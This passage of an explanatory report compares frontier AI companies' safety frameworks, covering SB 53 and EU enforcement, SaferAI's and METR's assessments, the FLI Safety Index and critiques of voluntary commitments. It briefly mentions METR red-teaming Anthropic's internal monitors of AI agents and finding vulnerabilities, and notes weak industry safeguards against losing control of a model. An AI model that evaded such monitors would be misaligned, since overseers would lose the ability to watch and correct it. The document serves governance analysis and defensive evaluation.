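For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is less than half an hour of that company's turnover. A California lawsuit is more likely to influence a company through the publicity and legal discovery it would bring than through the fine itself.

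Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and there appears to be no public case under the law so far. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was only an allegation. From 2027, California's emergency office and attorney general must publish anonymized annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports. These should give the first indication of how often employees use the legal channels.

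SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer must follow its own published framework, so the attorney general can enforce each specific promise in it. If OpenAI moved its 30-minute rule into the Frontier Governance Framework, a team that took 40 minutes could expose the company to a penalty, whereas the same delay would probably be lawful if the framework said only that staff would respond "as appropriate". Legislators could remove this incentive by setting a few minimum procedures for every company, such as a deadline for pausing a model after an unresolved alert.

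## What outside reviewers found in the texts

California's law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, but outside reviewers found the frameworks vague before the law took effect. They mainly examined whether outsiders could hold a company to its framework, but some of their evidence also shows whether an employee could act on it.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, produced the most detailed scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' texts with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards and security, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and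 up to 100% for a full and firm commitment, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a smaller developer, came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard to show how far AI companies are from industries with decades of practice. But a framework that combined the best promise any company had already made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

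Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first depends on how much weight governance gets. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, but OpenAI's average across the other three areas is higher, at 33% to Anthropic's 29%.

Some items scored close to zero across the industry. No company scored above 10% for a process to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, although Anthropic's current policy lets the reviewers of its Risk Reports publish criticism.

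Every company also scored below 25% on risk tolerance, meaning how much harm it would accept and at what probability. OpenAI defines severe harm but doesn't say what chance of it the company would accept. Suppose evaluators estimate that releasing a model carries a 0.5% chance of severe harm each year. They could recommend release if the company's limit were 1%, but not if it were 0.1%. Without a limit, they could agree on the estimate and still not know what to recommend. Such estimates would be very rough, though, and a team under pressure might adjust its estimate to fit the limit.

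### What the scores mean for staff

The overall score is a poor guide to whether staff could follow a framework, because many of the criteria concern other things, such as public disclosure. Some individual results are more useful, and the table matches them to the questions a procedure must answer before staff can carry it out.

| Question | Closest criterion | Leading example | The rest of the industry |
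|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger observable? | How often to test | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Is the measurement defined? | Numerical capability thresholds | OpenAI's test for a fivefold speed-up in progress | 8 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Who decides? | A named owner for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | 9 of 12 scored 25% or less |
| Who decides? | A protocol for going ahead or stopping | Six companies, 75% | 10 of 12 scored at least 50% |
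| What is the action? | Escalation in an emergency | NVIDIA, 75% | 5 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| What happens by default? | A halt until safeguards are adequate | Four companies, 50% | The other 8 scored 25% or less |

Several of the best answers come from companies with low overall scores. NVIDIA got 16% overall but promises regular safety drills, which OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped from their frameworks. Amazon, which got 18%, says that when a model crosses a threshold, the report must go to the senior vice-president for the model's team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. G42, an Emirati company, lists the four posts on the board that governs its frontier models.

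OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily copy these provisions. However, Stelling and colleagues caution that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third-place score of 24% warrants some caution too.

Anthropic's perfect mark for its testing schedule is out of date, because the researchers scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and Anthropic has since dropped that schedule.

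Stelling and colleagues also tracked changes in wording. In version 3.0 of its framework, issued in September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three councils with "appropriate governance function", so a tester could no longer look up which bodies might be responsible. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The researchers object that neither company clearly justified the changes, so readers cannot tell whether they reflect lessons learned or weaker commitments.

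### Counting what the policies include

METR's comparison of the same twelve companies, updated in December 2025, is much more favourable because it records only whether a policy contains a given element. METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies, a testing schedule in nine, and some form of accountability in all twelve.

The two studies are compatible, but their results differ widely. SaferAI scored seven companies at 10% or less for how often they test, and at most five higher. At least four of the nine testing schedules that METR counted therefore belong to companies that scored 10% or less. METR's count is useful for finding the relevant passage in each policy, but it would mislead a regulator who treated it as a list of working procedures.

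### Sorting OpenAI's clauses by their force

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used a method from the study of design that examines affordances, which are the things an object makes possible for a particular user. A staircase affords a way upstairs to someone who can climb it but not to someone in a wheelchair. The researchers treated OpenAI's framework as the object and asked what each clause does for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. A clause can demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. People can work around a request but not a demand.

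One clause lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore approve a launch without the group's advice, and the group has no power to block it.

Under another clause, the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. Coggins and colleagues class this as a *request* for the board to step in. They could equally have said that it *allows* the board to do so, since "may" normally gives permission, so the labels involve some judgment. Either way, the board breaks no rule if it does nothing.

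The researchers found no demands in the document and concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation. A strong part of their reasoning is that the chief executive controls the resources for testing, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice, so a determined chief executive could skip any safeguard.

They also argue that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every written policy, including binding ones. A nuclear plant's technical specifications are also only a document, yet they bind the plant because a regulator can enforce them. Whether a clause is a demand therefore depends partly on who can enforce it, which the clause may not show.

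The analysis has other weaknesses. Its tables leave out the instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold, which comes about as close to a demand as anything in OpenAI's text. It also describes Sam Altman as a current leader of the board's safety committee, although he left the committee in 2024. It faults OpenAI for asking for tests in only three of 24 categories of AI risk, but the other categories include discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophic risks can reasonably leave to other policies.

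An evaluator who wants to follow the framework can also carry out a clause that only requests a step, if the request is detailed enough to follow. Whether the clause is binding matters when someone more senior wants to skip the step.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers six subjects, one of which is the companies' safety frameworks. Seven experts on AI and its governance reviewed the evidence on nine companies, and those assigned to each subject gave letter grades. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

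Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second in SaferAI's study, but this is weak confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The panel ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attributed a similar difference with an earlier edition of the index to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta had described its risk scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind more often used wording that left it discretion.

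The panel's comments are more useful than its grades to anyone trying to follow a framework. It was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI has numerical limits but doesn't define who makes the decisions, and one reviewer thought this made the limits "effectively non-binding". The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

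The institute also sent the companies a survey, and five replied. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Readers could not have learned this from the Preparedness Framework, which sets no date for outside tests.

Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average grades, so a C could mean that everyone found a framework mediocre or that the panel was split. The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

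### What a reader of public texts can miss

These studies cannot show what happens inside a company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that has strong procedures but publishes little about them, and overrate one that publishes detailed promises but breaks them. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute likewise had to assume that official reports were truthful.

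Reviewers with inside access can find problems that they couldn't find by reading a policy. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents internally, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who read only a framework's text could give it full marks for promising such monitoring and miss these vulnerabilities.

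SaferAI's scoring criteria reward detail for its own sake to some extent. A 75% mark requires "substantial detail" and a 90% mark requires "comprehensive detail". Amazon got the highest score for protecting model weights, partly because it wrote almost three pages on the subject and named its encryption standards. Encryption is a sensible control, but it doesn't stop an employee who is authorised to decrypt the files. SaferAI's researchers warn that a company could score well for defining thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

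A company may not get credit for a standard even if it states a precise number. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a minimum refusal rate. But xAI's limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries looks very much like one. The reviewers may have counted it as a measure of risk instead, in which case the score depended on how they classified the limit.

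But the call for detail has a practical basis. A detail matters if an employee would act differently without it. A security engineer probably doesn't need a public policy to name the encryption standard, but a tester with an alarming result needs to know who must receive it, and an engineer on call needs to know how long a decision may take.

### Are frameworks mainly reassurance?

Some critics think the frameworks mainly make companies look more constrained than they are. On this view, a company can always claim to meet a standard that does not specify how much protection is enough, and the people who decide how much is enough benefit from the release. If a clear promise becomes expensive, the company rewrites it, so the only promises that survive are those it would have kept anyway. The frameworks may also make governments feel less need to regulate. Coggins and colleagues suggest that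 companies may have adopted voluntary commitments partly to avoid regulation.

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, makes many of these criticisms of OpenAI. Its commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it specifies no level of assurance for the safeguards. It advises readers to expect OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants", and doubts that the Safety Advisory Group or the board would successfully object. Its best evidence is that OpenAI committed in 2023 to having qualified outsiders audit its evaluations and then, according to the commentary, ignored that commitment. The 2025 version provides for outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, which the commentary calls weaker but more honest.

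In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz thinks every precaution in OpenAI's framework makes good business sense, and he sees no sign of the company accepting a bad business decision for the sake of safety. If he is right, the framework describes what a prudent company would do anyway and offers little protection when safety and profit conflict.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy strengthened the critics' case. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the rewrite had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to really pause.

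The best reply is that frameworks made companies prepare, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 and OpenAI did for its first High model in biology. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken. His account is useful because he worked with the policy, but he was also arguing against stricter requirements, which gave him a reason to emphasise the effort. Mowshowitz himself credits OpenAI with planning to start work on safeguards before the dangerous capabilities arrive.

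Showing that the frameworks caused this work is harder. A company could be ruined if its model helped someone build a biological weapon, so it has a commercial reason to prevent that even without a framework. But a named threshold can help a department decide which safeguard to build first, which a general wish to avoid disaster doesn't do. This effect may not reach everyone. The former OpenAI employee could never really tell what the company had promised, so he or she was evidently getting little guidance from those promises.

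Companies can also reply that a public text should leave some details out. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results to protect safety or intellectual property. Those are fair reasons to withhold what sets off an alert, but not to withhold who may pause a model. Companies can let an outsider test the details that must stay private, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

The remaining defence of vague rules is that rigid ones can become outdated, but that is a reason to revise rules rather than to keep them vague. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and Williams and Freund argue that the industry should not settle on one approach too early. Anthropic's abandoned three-month testing deadline supports their argument. Still, a company can revise a specific rule at least as easily as a vague one, and it can explain the change, as Anthropic did at length in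 February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to internal learning than to outside accountability. That may be true for the policy teams who revise them, but an evaluator who has to report this week learns little from wording such as "as appropriate".
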